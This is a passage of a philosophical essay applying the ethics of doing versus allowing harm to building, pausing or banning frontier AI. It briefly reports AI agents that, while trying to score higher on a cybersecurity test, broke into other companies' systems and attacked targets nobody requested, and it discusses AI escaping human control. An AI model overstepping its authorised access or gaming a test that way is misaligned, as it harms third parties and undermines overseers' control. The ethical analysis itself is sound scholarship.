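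Shelly Kagan suggested a sliding threshold, on which a risky act needs to do less good to be justified when it is less likely to cause harm. Douglas Portmore objected that, on Kagan's formulation, the number of people at risk would make no difference. Unruh avoids this by making the strength of the reason against an act, rather than its permissibility, depend on the probability of doing harm, so that other factors, such as the number of victims, can affect that strength too. Someone who pushes a boulder with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a person needs a better justification than someone who fails to remove an equal risk. But the push might be permissible if it were certain to save a life.

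The AI debate needs this version of the asymmetry because it compares equal risks. It also makes Nozick's question much less troubling, at least for moderate deontologists, who can say that driving to work imposes a risk so small that ordinary benefits outweigh the reason against it. Absolutists can't give this answer because they think constraints never give way. Moderates still have to say how much benefit is enough and who has to receive it, and anyone who writes a numerical limit into a rule will have to deal with small risks that add up.

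### Paying for the risk

Another proposal is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. This works well for dented cars but less well for deaths, because the money goes to someone other than the victim. Promising Victim's family a large sum would not make it acceptable for Bob to push the boulder at Victim. Payment in advance would at least reach the person put at risk. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* (2021) cites David McCarthy's view that people can be owed compensation for a risk even if it never harms them.

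People would have to be compensated for the risk of extinction in advance, because afterward nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If people wanted $50,000 each, on average, to accept a 1% risk of death, compensating eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Developers might reply that the benefits of AI are themselves the payment, but those benefits would arrive mostly in the future, and only if the catastrophe did not happen.

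Liability also normally makes people careful, because they expect to pay for the damage they do. But if a disaster that killed ten thousand people would bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to avoid one that would kill everybody.

Unruh, following Barbara Fried, separates whether to prohibit an act, which depends on what people could know beforehand, from whether to compensate its victims, which depends on what happened. For most technologies, compensation can partly make up for a mistaken decision to go ahead. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so the whole justification has to be in place before anyone builds the system. This is a reason to demand more evidence of safety in advance than people demand for cars, although it does not show how much more.

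Nobody can compensate a patient who dies of cancer during a halt, either. But a society that halted AI would still exist, and it could spend more on medical research or support the people who lost the most.

### Hansson's exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose one to risk, assumes that this right has exceptions, and tests a series of rules for what they are. The first permits any risk that a greater benefit outweighs. This is roughly what professional risk analysts do, but it allows a factory to endanger its neighbours for everyone else's benefit. The second requires a greater benefit for the person at risk. This is too strict, because someone who gains nothing from a stranger's driving could forbid it.

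Hansson allows people to exchange risks. If everybody may drive, each person accepts a risk from the others and gains the freedom to impose a similar risk on them. The risks can also differ. For example, someone may live near a dangerous factory whose products they never use, while the factory that makes what they do use endangers somebody else far away. To judge whether such exchanges are acceptable, we have to consider whether each person gains from the whole social system of risk-taking.

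Even that rule would permit a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a condition of fairness. His final rule is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of "an equitable social ...".

Driving easily satisfies Hansson's rule. Frontier AI (the most capable systems) does not look much like an exchange of risks, since a handful of companies expose everybody else to a danger that few could impose in return. Its supporters would have to argue that people receive benefits in exchange for the risk, such as better medicine. Hansson's rule would require them to show that each exposed person gains, not just humanity as a whole, and that the gains are shared fairly, including with people in countries that have no AI companies.

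One weakness of the rule is that Hansson does not say where one system of risk-taking ends and another begins. If all modern technology is a single system, almost everyone alive is better off for it, and the rule might permit AI's risks because of the benefits of antibiotics and clean water. If AI is a separate system, AI itself has to make each person better off. The example of the two factories requires a fairly broad reading of "system", but a very broad one would permit practically any risk.

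Steigleder compares the effects of generally prohibiting a risk with those of generally permitting it, which gives a clearer answer here. A general prohibition on some risks, plausibly including those of driving, would take away too much of people's freedom to act. For other risks, a general permission would do too much damage to the well-being of those affected, so anyone who imposes such a risk needs a sufficient reason. Building machines that might kill everyone belongs in this second group, because people would find it hard to live under a general permission to do so.

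### Eight billion small risks, or one

Contractualism is the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints, and they do not normally add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. When an act is risky, they disagree about how strong a person's complaint is. On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick has defended, its strength depends on the person's prospects when the decision is made, so a small chance of death gives only a small complaint. On the ex post view, its strength depends on what somebody ends up suffering.

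T. M. Scanlon's example of a bridge shows why both views are attractive. It seems fine to build a bridge to make travel more convenient, despite a small risk that a worker will die, but it would not be fine to order a particular worker to build it, knowing that he would die. Yet from the ex post point of view there may be such a worker, and the only difference is that nobody yet knows who he is.

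Suppose that a technology gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the risks are independent, as with a drug that occasionally causes a fatal reaction, the death toll will almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. If there is one shared risk, as with a machine that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, most likely nobody will die.

| | Chance that a given person dies | Chance that somebody dies | Expected deaths |
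|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1 in a million | almost 100% | 8,000 |
| One shared risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

Someone who judges by expected deaths sees no difference between the two cases. An ex ante contractualist doesn't either, because each person's prospects are the same in both. On that view, even a small benefit to everyone might justify either technology.

The ex post view treats the two technologies differently. When the risks are independent, people will almost certainly die, and each of them will have a very strong complaint, having lost their life for other people's modest benefits. When the risk is shared, it is very unlikely that anyone will have such a complaint. Michael Otsuka holds that a complaint should be discounted by the probability that someone will suffer the harm, which makes the shared risk about a million times easier to justify.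 An ex post contractualist who did not discount complaints at all would condemn both technologies and most ordinary activities.

Contractualists are much more relaxed about the technology that could end humanity because they consider complaints one at a time, so eight billion deaths produce no stronger complaint than one. This may seem perverse, and considering future generations does not help much. The essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which applies contractualism to charity, points out that any particular future person has a minute chance of ever existing and therefore an extremely weak claim. People who think extinction is especially bad because of the lost future need another moral theory, or at least an addition to contractualism.

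Many people want to avoid large disasters more than the expected number of deaths would suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who maximizes expected value must prefer a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death, because the expected toll is half as large. A cautious person could reasonably disagree. Hansson also questions the usual argument for going by expected deaths, that outcomes average out over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, then about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. But there will never be enough nuclear wars for the results to average out, and the same is true of extinction.

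The risk that AI kills everyone is clearly shared. It arises because nobody knows how a system would behave, and everyone is in the same position. Other AI risks, such as medical software occasionally misdiagnosing a patient, are closer to independent.

The dispute between the two kinds of contractualist matters less when the risk is shared. If either everybody dies or nobody does, the chance that somebody dies equals the chance that any particular person dies. An ex ante contractualist and one who discounts as Otsuka does will therefore give the complaint the same weight. The size of the risk matters much more, and few people who worry about AI think it is as low as one in a million.

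At a 10% risk, each person has a substantial complaint on either view, and the ex ante contractualist has to ask what each person gets in return. A child who would otherwise live another seventy years loses seven expected years. To make up for that, AI would have to add about eight years to her life if she survives. Someone with nine years left would need only one extra year. An ex ante contractualist could therefore accept even a large risk from AI if the medicine were good enough. The ex post view may favor AI even more, because some people will almost certainly die for lack of AI medicine during a long halt, while deaths caused by AI are only possible. Neither view implies the asymmetry by itself. Its defenders have to add that a complaint about being killed is stronger than an equally likely complaint about not being saved.

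Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a way to combine the two views. Unruh's worry about combining them comes from another puzzle about risk, which threatens the asymmetry more seriously than Nozick's does.

### The argument that everyone should do nothing

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm ought to do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd, and therefore a reason to doubt the constraints.

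The argument begins with the enormous effects of ordinary acts. Someone who drives to the supermarket delays other drivers by a moment. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. If it does, a different child is born, who goes on to delay other people and have children. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Over the centuries, one trip to the supermarket may lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It probably prevents about as many, since there is no reason to expect more harm than good.

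A consequentialist can let the deaths an act might prevent offset the deaths it might cause. A deontologist apparently cannot, because saving one stranger does not make up for killing another. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice that earn a dollar for anyone who rolls them. A low roll saves somebody's life, and a high roll kills somebody. Most deontologists would say it is wrong to roll, and driving to the supermarket looks very similar.

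The dice example also shows that deontologists need a second asymmetry. The claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it does not explain why it is wrong to run over one person on the way to rescue five, because the driver also does good by rescuing the five. Deontologists must add that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.

They might try to restore the balance by giving more weight to good that people bring about than to good that they allow. But suppose someone has a vial of medicine that could save one person if they used it themselves, or five if they left it for somebody else to use. They should obviously leave it, so saving a life oneself cannot have that kind of extra weight.

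A person who stays at home, by contrast, seems merely to allow whatever happens outside. The unforeseeable effects of going out therefore count against going out, and they are so numerous that they outweigh the foreseeable benefits, even when the purpose is to save a child's life. The conclusion is that people should stay still.

If this worked, it would defeat the reply to the symmetry argument. The constraint would forbid building AI because doing so would cause countless unforeseeable deaths, but it would also forbid writing a treaty, inspecting a data centre or campaigning for a pause for the same reason.

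One way to resist the argument is to ignore effects that nobody can foresee, but people can foresee that there will be deaths, even though they cannot say whose. Unruh compares this to pouring an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous one day. Another way is to deny that sitting still always merely allows harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the first suffocates the second by not moving, the first has surely killed the second. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that such cases leave them less than fully confident that the argument requires immobility, but they suspect that it would then require something almost as unattractive, such as a life without plans.

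The 2021 version of *The Paralysis Argument* instead recommends accepting a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the distant future. Someone who accepted this would judge AI largely by its effects over thousands of years. The asymmetry would then matter little in the AI debate, which would mostly be about which course made a good long-term future more likely.

### Unruh's reply

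Charlotte Unruh thinks deontologists can avoid the problem without accepting such a demanding duty. In one of her cases, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on the traffic. In a second, the rock is already there and Ann leaves it. In a third, Ann swaps the rock for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment and so onto a different car.

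If the new rock kills someone, Ann has done harm. But the drivers were already in danger, and she has not increased it for any of them. Unruh argues that this makes the reason against her act much weaker than when she puts a rock on an empty rail. The trip to the supermarket is like the swap because, for any person living two hundred years from now, it is as likely to prevent their early death as to cause it.

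In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh ties the constraint to this kind of increase. If an act raises nobody's ex ante risk of harm, doing harm is no harder to justify than merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing harm reverses the condition in its summary, where doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour does *not* increase anyone's risk. That must be a slip, because the constraint would then apply to the supermarket trip but not to putting a rock on an empty rail.

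A case from Frances Kamm poses a problem for this reply. A community considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will not let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients inside. Buying the ambulance would improve everyone's chance of survival, yet it seems wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that improving everyone's prospects does not remove the constraint against doing harm.

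Unruh agrees about the ambulance, but answers that her condition concerns each particular harm, not a person's overall prospects. The ambulance makes it more likely that residents will be run over, and better treatment for other injuries does not change that. Similarly, a company whose product raised the risk of one cancer and lowered the risk of another would still be increasing people's risk of the first. The case would be different if the community bought an ordinary ambulance and trained its drivers, so that ambulances caused no more accidents than before.

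A critic may say that being run over by an ambulance and dying in some other road accident are the same harm, so the ambulance reduces that harm. Unruh replies that the ambulance only helps people after other accidents and does not prevent them. This distinction is reasonable, but the reply depends on how we sort harms into kinds, which people could disagree about in harder cases.

Another objection is that Ann ought to care about having killed someone, whatever the odds were beforehand. Unruh replies with a case in which an officer has two stores of a vaccine, each with the same share of contaminated vials. Using the second store is slightly more convenient, although different people will then fall ill. This seems permissible. The officer should take reasonable precautions and may owe compensation to those who fall ill, but neither duty is a reason to use the first store.

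She also sees trouble here for mixing ex ante and ex post reasoning. Suppose a demon forces someone either to drive to the supermarket or to fire at a sleeping stranger's hand with a gun that has very many chambers, almost all empty. The drive is practically certain to cause a death eventually, while the gun will probably not go off. If the ex post perspective counted as a reason against acting, the person might have to pull the trigger, which is implausible.

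### Does building AI pass the test?

Under Unruh's condition, building a frontier AI system differs from driving to the supermarket. A driver has no more reason to think the trip will kill a given person than that it will save them. AI developers have specific reasons to think that a system more capable than people might escape human control and kill people, and many developers say so. They have no comparable reason to think that building the system makes people less likely to die in that way. Building it therefore raises everyone's risk of a particular harm, and the constraint applies with its usual strength. A cure for cancer would not cancel that added risk, for the same reason that better hospital care does not cancel the risk from the ambulance, though the cure might matter a great deal to people deciding whether to accept the risk.

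Unruh also defends a permission to impose small risks. Using a gas oven carries some risk of an explosion, but banning every activity of that kind would leave people with little control over their own lives. The permission doesn't cover dropping stones from a balcony for fun, because giving that up is a small sacrifice. Developers would find it hard to claim this permission, because most of their own estimates of the risk are not small and few people would lose control of their lives if nobody could build superintelligence.

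A better defence for an individual company is that a rival would build the same thing anyway. If the company's system killed people, the company would still be doing harm, like Howard-Snyder's assassin. But under Unruh's condition, the reason against going ahead would be weaker if people would face exactly the same risk either way, as it is when Ann swaps the rocks. A company that was more careful than its rivals might even lower the risk by building the system first.

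The defence requires the risk to be exactly the same, which is a demanding condition. Unruh notes that someone who shoots a victim before another gunman can do so removes whatever chance the victim had of escaping. A company that builds first likewise removes the chance that its rival would have failed or that a government would have intervened, and by competing it may have made the rival hurry. The companies also cannot use the defence as a group, because the risk would be lower if they all stopped.

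It is harder to say whether the constraint applies to a halt. A halt's untraceable effects on later generations can be set aside, as they can for building AI, because they are as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Its traceable effects are on people such as cancer patients. A halt does not raise a patient's risk of dying compared with a world in which nobody develops advanced AI, but it might compared with what would have happened if the government had left the companies alone. Unruh measures Ann's effect on the drivers against what would have happened if Ann had done nothing, and by that standard a halt could well increase the patient's risk. The constraint would then apply to the halt as well, provided that stopping someone else from developing a cure counts as doing harm rather than allowing it.

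## Who does harm and who allows it when AI is built, delayed or banned?

A company that stops its own AI project and a government that stops everybody else's could delay the same cure by the same number of years. The patients who die in the meantime lose just as much either way. But the company has only declined to help them, while the government has prevented help that others were going to give.

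A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on other people, while a government that permits it only allows the company to do so. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore favours restraint by companies. It may also favour governments leaving companies alone, since a ban blocks a possible rescue, while permission only fails to prevent a possible harm. If so, the reply to the symmetry argument gives developers a strong reason to stop, but also gives governments a reason not to make them stop.

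Few governments merely permit AI, however. A government that subsidises data centres or buys AI systems for its army is helping to build AI, so it can't as easily say that it only allows the risk.

### A company that waits

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks and does not affect models already on sale. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people want. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. Amodei said that no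 particular incident prompted the decision.

Suppose the new model would have helped find a drug six weeks sooner, and some patients die who would otherwise have lived. Anthropic has allowed their deaths. The patients lose only what they would have had with the company's help, which Kamm thinks gives them a weaker claim. Her other reason for judging letting die less severely than killing also applies, since the alternative is to interfere with Anthropic by making it carry on.

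Anthropic acted to bring about the delay, but that makes no difference. Jeff McMahan's case Impoverished Village resembles the cancelled payment to the starving child. A man learns that, because of a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in a remote village, and he phones to stop it. He may be selfish, but he seems only to have allowed the villagers' deaths, because he was calling off his own aid. A company that cancels a training run is also calling off its own aid.

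In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits". He has personal reasons to feel strongly about this, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But "deprives" suggests taking away something people already have or are owed, and nobody yet has the benefits of a model that doesn't exist. Anthropic still needs a reason to withhold those benefits, but a weaker one than it would need to impose an equal risk.

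### A government that stops others

Suppose the man in Impoverished Village wants the villagers to have his money, but a neighbour blocks the transfer. That seems much worse than the man cancelling his own donation. Philosophers call the neighbour's act barrier removal, which means harming someone by taking away or blocking what would have saved them. A ban on AI looks more like blocking someone else's donation than cancelling one's own.

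Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier that protects someone from harm counts as doing harm or allowing it. The standard example is McMahan's Burning Building, in which a person jumps from a burning building toward a self-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. If the person's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to have killed them. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch several other people jumping from elsewhere, the firefighter seems only to have let the first person die, even though the result for that person is the same.

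The Hospital case is similar. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive, all of whom will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. Most people would say the doctor has allowed a death, although they would call it killing if the patient's enemy crept in and switched off the machine.

McMahan's explanation is that the firefighter and the doctor are withdrawing aid they were still providing. On his account, someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs more effort from them or has not yet started to work. Otherwise they do harm. So if Anthropic switches off a medical model running on its own servers, it merely allows the harm that follows, because the model needs the company's continued support. But if Anthropic had given a hospital a copy that ran without any help,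 and later broke in and deleted it, the company would be harming the patients who depended on that copy.

A government that bans AI did not provide the AI, so by McMahan's test it does harm to the patients whom AI would have saved. McMahan makes an exception for people who act on each other's behalf or as a team, so a second firefighter may move the first one's net. A government that had paid for the research might claim this exception, but it would be harder to claim against private companies that want to go ahead.

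Nobody has yet built the AI that would cure these patients, so a ban would be like stopping the firefighter before he got the net out of the truck. This difference hardly helps the government, because timing did not matter in the case of the neighbour's furnace, which Woollard discusses in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, and the enemy would have no better excuse for locking the firefighter in the truck than for pulling away the net. But because the AI does not exist yet, it is less certain that anyone would die as a result of a ban.

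Samuel Rickless rejects McMahan's division and holds that removing a barrier to an existing threat always counts as allowing harm. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would merely allow the one to die. Legislators who ban AI to save people from it resemble this passer-by. Rickless must also explain Gallows, in which someone opens the trap door beneath an innocent man with a noose around his neck. This is obviously killing, although the trap door was a barrier between the man and his death. Rickless answers that nothing threatened the man until the door opened. Cancer, unlike the noose, is already killing people before any government bans AI.

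But malice cannot fully explain why some versions of Burning Building count as doing harm and others as allowing it. Woollard imagines a private citizen who needs a net to save his wife, Violet. If he takes back his own net from under a stranger, he seems to act permissibly and merely allows the stranger's death. If the net belongs to the stranger, taking it seems wrong and counts as doing harm. His motive is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from who owns the net. AI belongs neither to the government that would ban it nor to the patients it might save, so a ban matches neither version.

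Other philosophers treat barrier removal as a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the person who removes the resources the victim needs does not own them. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources. He thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource, and that the relevant constraints do not come from rights people have independently of politics. On his view, how we should judge a ban therefore depends heavily on what authority a legislature has over the companies' property.

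Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call removing a barrier to harm "enabling" it. The agent has done something relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process connects the action to it. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by Barry and colleagues suggest that ordinary people also treat enabling as a separate category.

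The accounts have quite different implications for a ban:

| Philosopher | Removing a barrier to harm | A government ban on AI that would have saved patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Doing harm, if the removal is active | Doing harm |
| McMahan | Doing harm, unless the agent is withdrawing their own continuing or unfinished aid | Doing harm, unless the government helped to provide the AI |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm | Harder to justify than allowing harm, easier than doing it |
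| Hanser | Preventing people from being saved | Worse than allowing harm, because the AI belongs to others |
| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |

Rickless's account is the only one that lets a government treat deaths caused by a ban like deaths from spending too little on medical research. On the other accounts, a ban needs a stronger justification than equally harmful inaction. Supporters of the asymmetry therefore can't assume that it favours a ban just because it implies that companies shouldn't build AI.

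### What the proposed Act would take away

A ban can involve many kinds of interference, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass.

Sanders and Casar propose, in their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to forbid everyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and people who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would then try to persuade other countries to prevent superintelligence too.

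The bill also covers less capable systems. As Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six listed "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies now make.

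If a hospital relied on one of these systems to find tumours, taking it away would resemble barrier removal, like pulling the net from under someone in mid-air, because patients would lose help they were already getting. A pause on a model that nobody has built takes away only a chance of help, perhaps a small one. The sponsors may not want to remove useful medical systems. Under their summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow the rest of a system to stay in use. But if the ban on possession does take existing help from patients, it is much harder to justify than the pause.

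Schlangen's more general complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak because any rule against imposing risk has to apply before the harm happens, as a law against drunk driving does. A better objection is that the bill covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, so it may ban a great many systems that endanger nobody.

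### Stopping a dangerous rescue

Supporters of a ban have a good answer to the charge that they would be blocking a rescue. In the earlier example, a mountain rescuer can get two injured passengers to hospital only by pushing a boulder onto a trapped man. If a passer-by blocks the rescuer's vehicle, the passengers die because somebody prevented their rescue, and on some accounts the passer-by has harmed them. Yet surely the passer-by acted rightly. The passengers were not entitled to be saved by crushing the trapped man, so they can't complain that the passer-by denied them that means of survival.

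If building superintelligence violates a constraint against endangering people, a government that prevents it is in the passer-by's position. The patients who lose a cure lose something valuable, but a developer could have provided it only by wronging others.

The analogy is imperfect because the passengers and the trapped man are different people, whereas AI would endanger the same people it might save. Stopping a rescue is much harder to justify when the rescue endangers only the person being rescued. For example, a passer-by does not help a patient by preventing a risky operation that the patient wants.

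The risks and benefits of AI differ from person to person. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of surviving the next ten years without advanced AI, and would have a 60% chance with AI medicine if AI did not kill everyone. If there is a 10% risk that it does, his overall chance of survival with AI is 54%. The same risk lowers a healthy child's chance of surviving those ten years from 99% to about 89%. A ban would take away the patient's better chance of survival, but it would protect the child from the added risk. The child is in roughly the position of the trapped man. Even if the patient's consent might justify exposing him to the risk, he can't consent on her behalf.

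So the answer works only if building AI is wrong. The passer-by may block the vehicle because the rescuer is about to crush someone. If the rescuer were only driving a little fast on an empty road, blocking the vehicle would be terrible, and the passer-by would be largely responsible for two deaths. A government that bans AI after badly overestimating its danger is like the passer-by in this second case. One that permits AI after badly underestimating the danger has failed to stop somebody else's wrongdoing. On most of the accounts in the table, the mistaken ban is worse than the mistaken permission when the stakes are equal. Governments therefore need good evidence of danger before they ban AI, though they don't need to show that a ban would prevent more deaths than it led to.

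A government may also restrict AI only as far as the danger requires. Similarly, the passer-by should not stop a rescuer who can drive round the boulder. Amodei denies that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself. If those laws could make building AI safe enough, a ban would prevent AI from saving people even though building it put others at little risk. If they could not, building AI under those laws would still put others in serious danger.

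### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers often defend their work by pointing to rivals who would soon build the same thing. The case of the assassin Sassan has already shown that a waiting substitute does not turn doing harm into allowing it. Howard-Snyder gives another case, which also addresses how wrong the conduct is. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim to death in the same way and at the same time. Franz has obviously killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not lessen Franz's wrongdoing at all.

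Woollard thinks people get confused here because they assume that a person does harm only if they make the difference to whether it happens. She alters Sassan's case by putting the second assassin behind a bulletproof shield. Now nothing Sassan can do will save the victim, but he still does harm if he fires.

Franz is a problem for Unruh's view that the constraint weakens when an act raises nobody's risk. He did not raise his victim's risk, since Hans would have killed the man anyway, yet his conduct seems no easier to justify. A natural answer is that Franz intends the suffering, which is seriously wrong whatever the victim's prospects. AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, so the defence that they raise nobody's risk may help them more than it helps Franz. But a company whose system is exactly as dangerous as its rival's also gives the public very few benefits that the rival would not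 have provided.

The defence is stronger if the company is safer than the rival it replaces. If Hans would kill every prisoner, while Franz would secretly let half of them escape, the prisoners have good reason to want Franz on duty. Franz still kills the rest, but he has a justification that he lacked in the original case. Amodei defends Anthropic in roughly this way, arguing that the world could face less danger from AI with a company run on its principles than without it.

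A careful company reduces the risk by building AI only if it takes a careless company's place. Suppose that a careless company working alone has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, it halves the risk. If both build and the dangers are independent, the risk rises to 28%. The careful company therefore needs about a 44% chance of replacing the careless one to avoid increasing the risk.

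Amodei's "race to the top" relies on Anthropic influencing its rivals, and he does not claim that it will displace them by building safe AI before they build unsafe AI. In his account, other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because they want to attract the same employees and customers. With the figures above, the world would be safer with both companies only if this influence cut the careless company's risk from 20% to below about 11%. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for competition for staff to produce. Amodei also concedes that a company in the lead, which has the most influence, speeds up the whole field.

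A careful company that holds back may lose some of the influence that was supposed to justify its building AI. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls his six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The rivals may also be less determined than Hans. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If each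 company is continuing mainly because of the others, "they would build it anyway" is true partly because of the companies' own choices. A developer that relies on this defence ought to welcome a law that stops everyone, because it would remove the developer's reason for building.

The defence also reduces the forgone benefit. If another company would build the same system a month later, patients lose only a month of its help when the first company stops. A developer can't consistently argue that stopping would achieve nothing because of its rivals and also that stopping would lead to millions of deaths. Amodei avoids the contradiction by arguing that not building AI would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. But the second outcome is a reason to worry about who builds AI, and it has little to do with whether cancer patients get the benefits.

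### When the machine does the harm

An AI catastrophe might result from decisions that no person made. Amodei's September essay describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a swarm that went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Could the developers of a more powerful swarm say that they merely allowed the harm the machines did?

Quinn's account suggests they couldn't always say this. He imagines someone riding a train to save people from drowning. A person is tied to the track ahead, and the rider could stop the train but chooses not to because they want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks the rider kills the person on the track, even though they do nothing, because the train is acting as their agent. If the rider had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, they would not have killed anyone.

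A company that leaves a harmful AI system running because it makes money resembles the passenger who wants to arrive. A company that fails to stop the system because its engineers are busy with another emergency resembles the passenger who doesn't care where the train goes. But both companies also built the system and turned it on, while neither passenger built the train. Building something dangerous is an action that needs its own justification.

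The harder question is whether the system's own decisions come between that action and the deaths. If a man sells a kitchen knife and the buyer murders someone, we don't normally say that the seller did harm, because the buyer chose freely and the seller did not give him his motives. But developers choose an AI system's training, which shapes its goals as well as its abilities. Similarly, someone who trains a dog badly and lets it loose in a playground can't shift the blame to the dog. Amodei himself says that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it. The more developers believe that, the less they can treat the model's behaviour as somebody else's doing.

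Kamm points out that some explanations of why doing harm is hard to justify appeal to an agent's personal point of view, and that these might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. The machine could then be exempt from the constraint against doing harm, but the people who made it would still be bound by it, because they do have a point of view.

Woollard argued in 2023 that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to designers and users of machines in ways that depend partly on norms and conventions people have yet to establish. If society comes to expect every developer to include a reliable way of shutting its systems down, and a developer leaves this out and a system kills people, we would probably say that the developer did harm. If society instead expects users to supervise their own systems, the same omission may look like a failure to provide extra help. Laws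 on AI would help to settle these expectations, so people debating those laws can't determine who does harm and who allows it by appealing to norms that the laws would create.

### Systems already on the loose

A developer may also find out that a system is dangerous only after releasing it. Failing to withdraw it looks like failing to prevent harm, but the harm would come from the developer's own act of releasing it.

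Philosophers discuss this problem through a case called Poisoner. In the morning, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison into a teapot from which one person drinks every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him. By keeping quiet, she would let her earlier act become a killing, though she would not be poisoning him a second time. In Ingmar Persson's related case, Spasm, someone holding a gun feels a spasm starting in their finger. They can stop it from pulling the trigger, and if they don't, they let themselves kill.

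Jason Hanna argues that letting oneself do harm falls somewhere between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose the poisoner can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning. We would normally expect her to save five people rather than one, but here it seems that she must give the warning. So she has a stronger duty to her victim than to people she could merely save. Now suppose that five people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain path. If letting herself kill the five were as bad as killing them now, she should presumably drive over the man, but it seems that she must not.

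Persson doubts that anyone can explain this middle position. One explanation would require giving more weight to what a person does now than to what they did earlier, and he finds it mysterious why the present should matter so much. Another would require people to be especially concerned about harm that comes from themselves, which he thinks self-indulgent. Hanna's examples seem to require both. Unruh considers classifying these cases as doing harm, allowing harm, or something separate that she calls "dallowing". She also points out that they are less unusual than they look, since countries deciding whether to limit the damage from their past carbon emissions are in a similar position.

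If an AI company learns that a model it sells can help people make biological weapons, its duty to withdraw the model is stronger than a bystander's duty to help. By analogy with Hanna's first example, the company should fix the problem even if its engineers could save more lives that week by working on a new drug. The forgone benefit counts for less than it would if the danger had come from somebody else's model.

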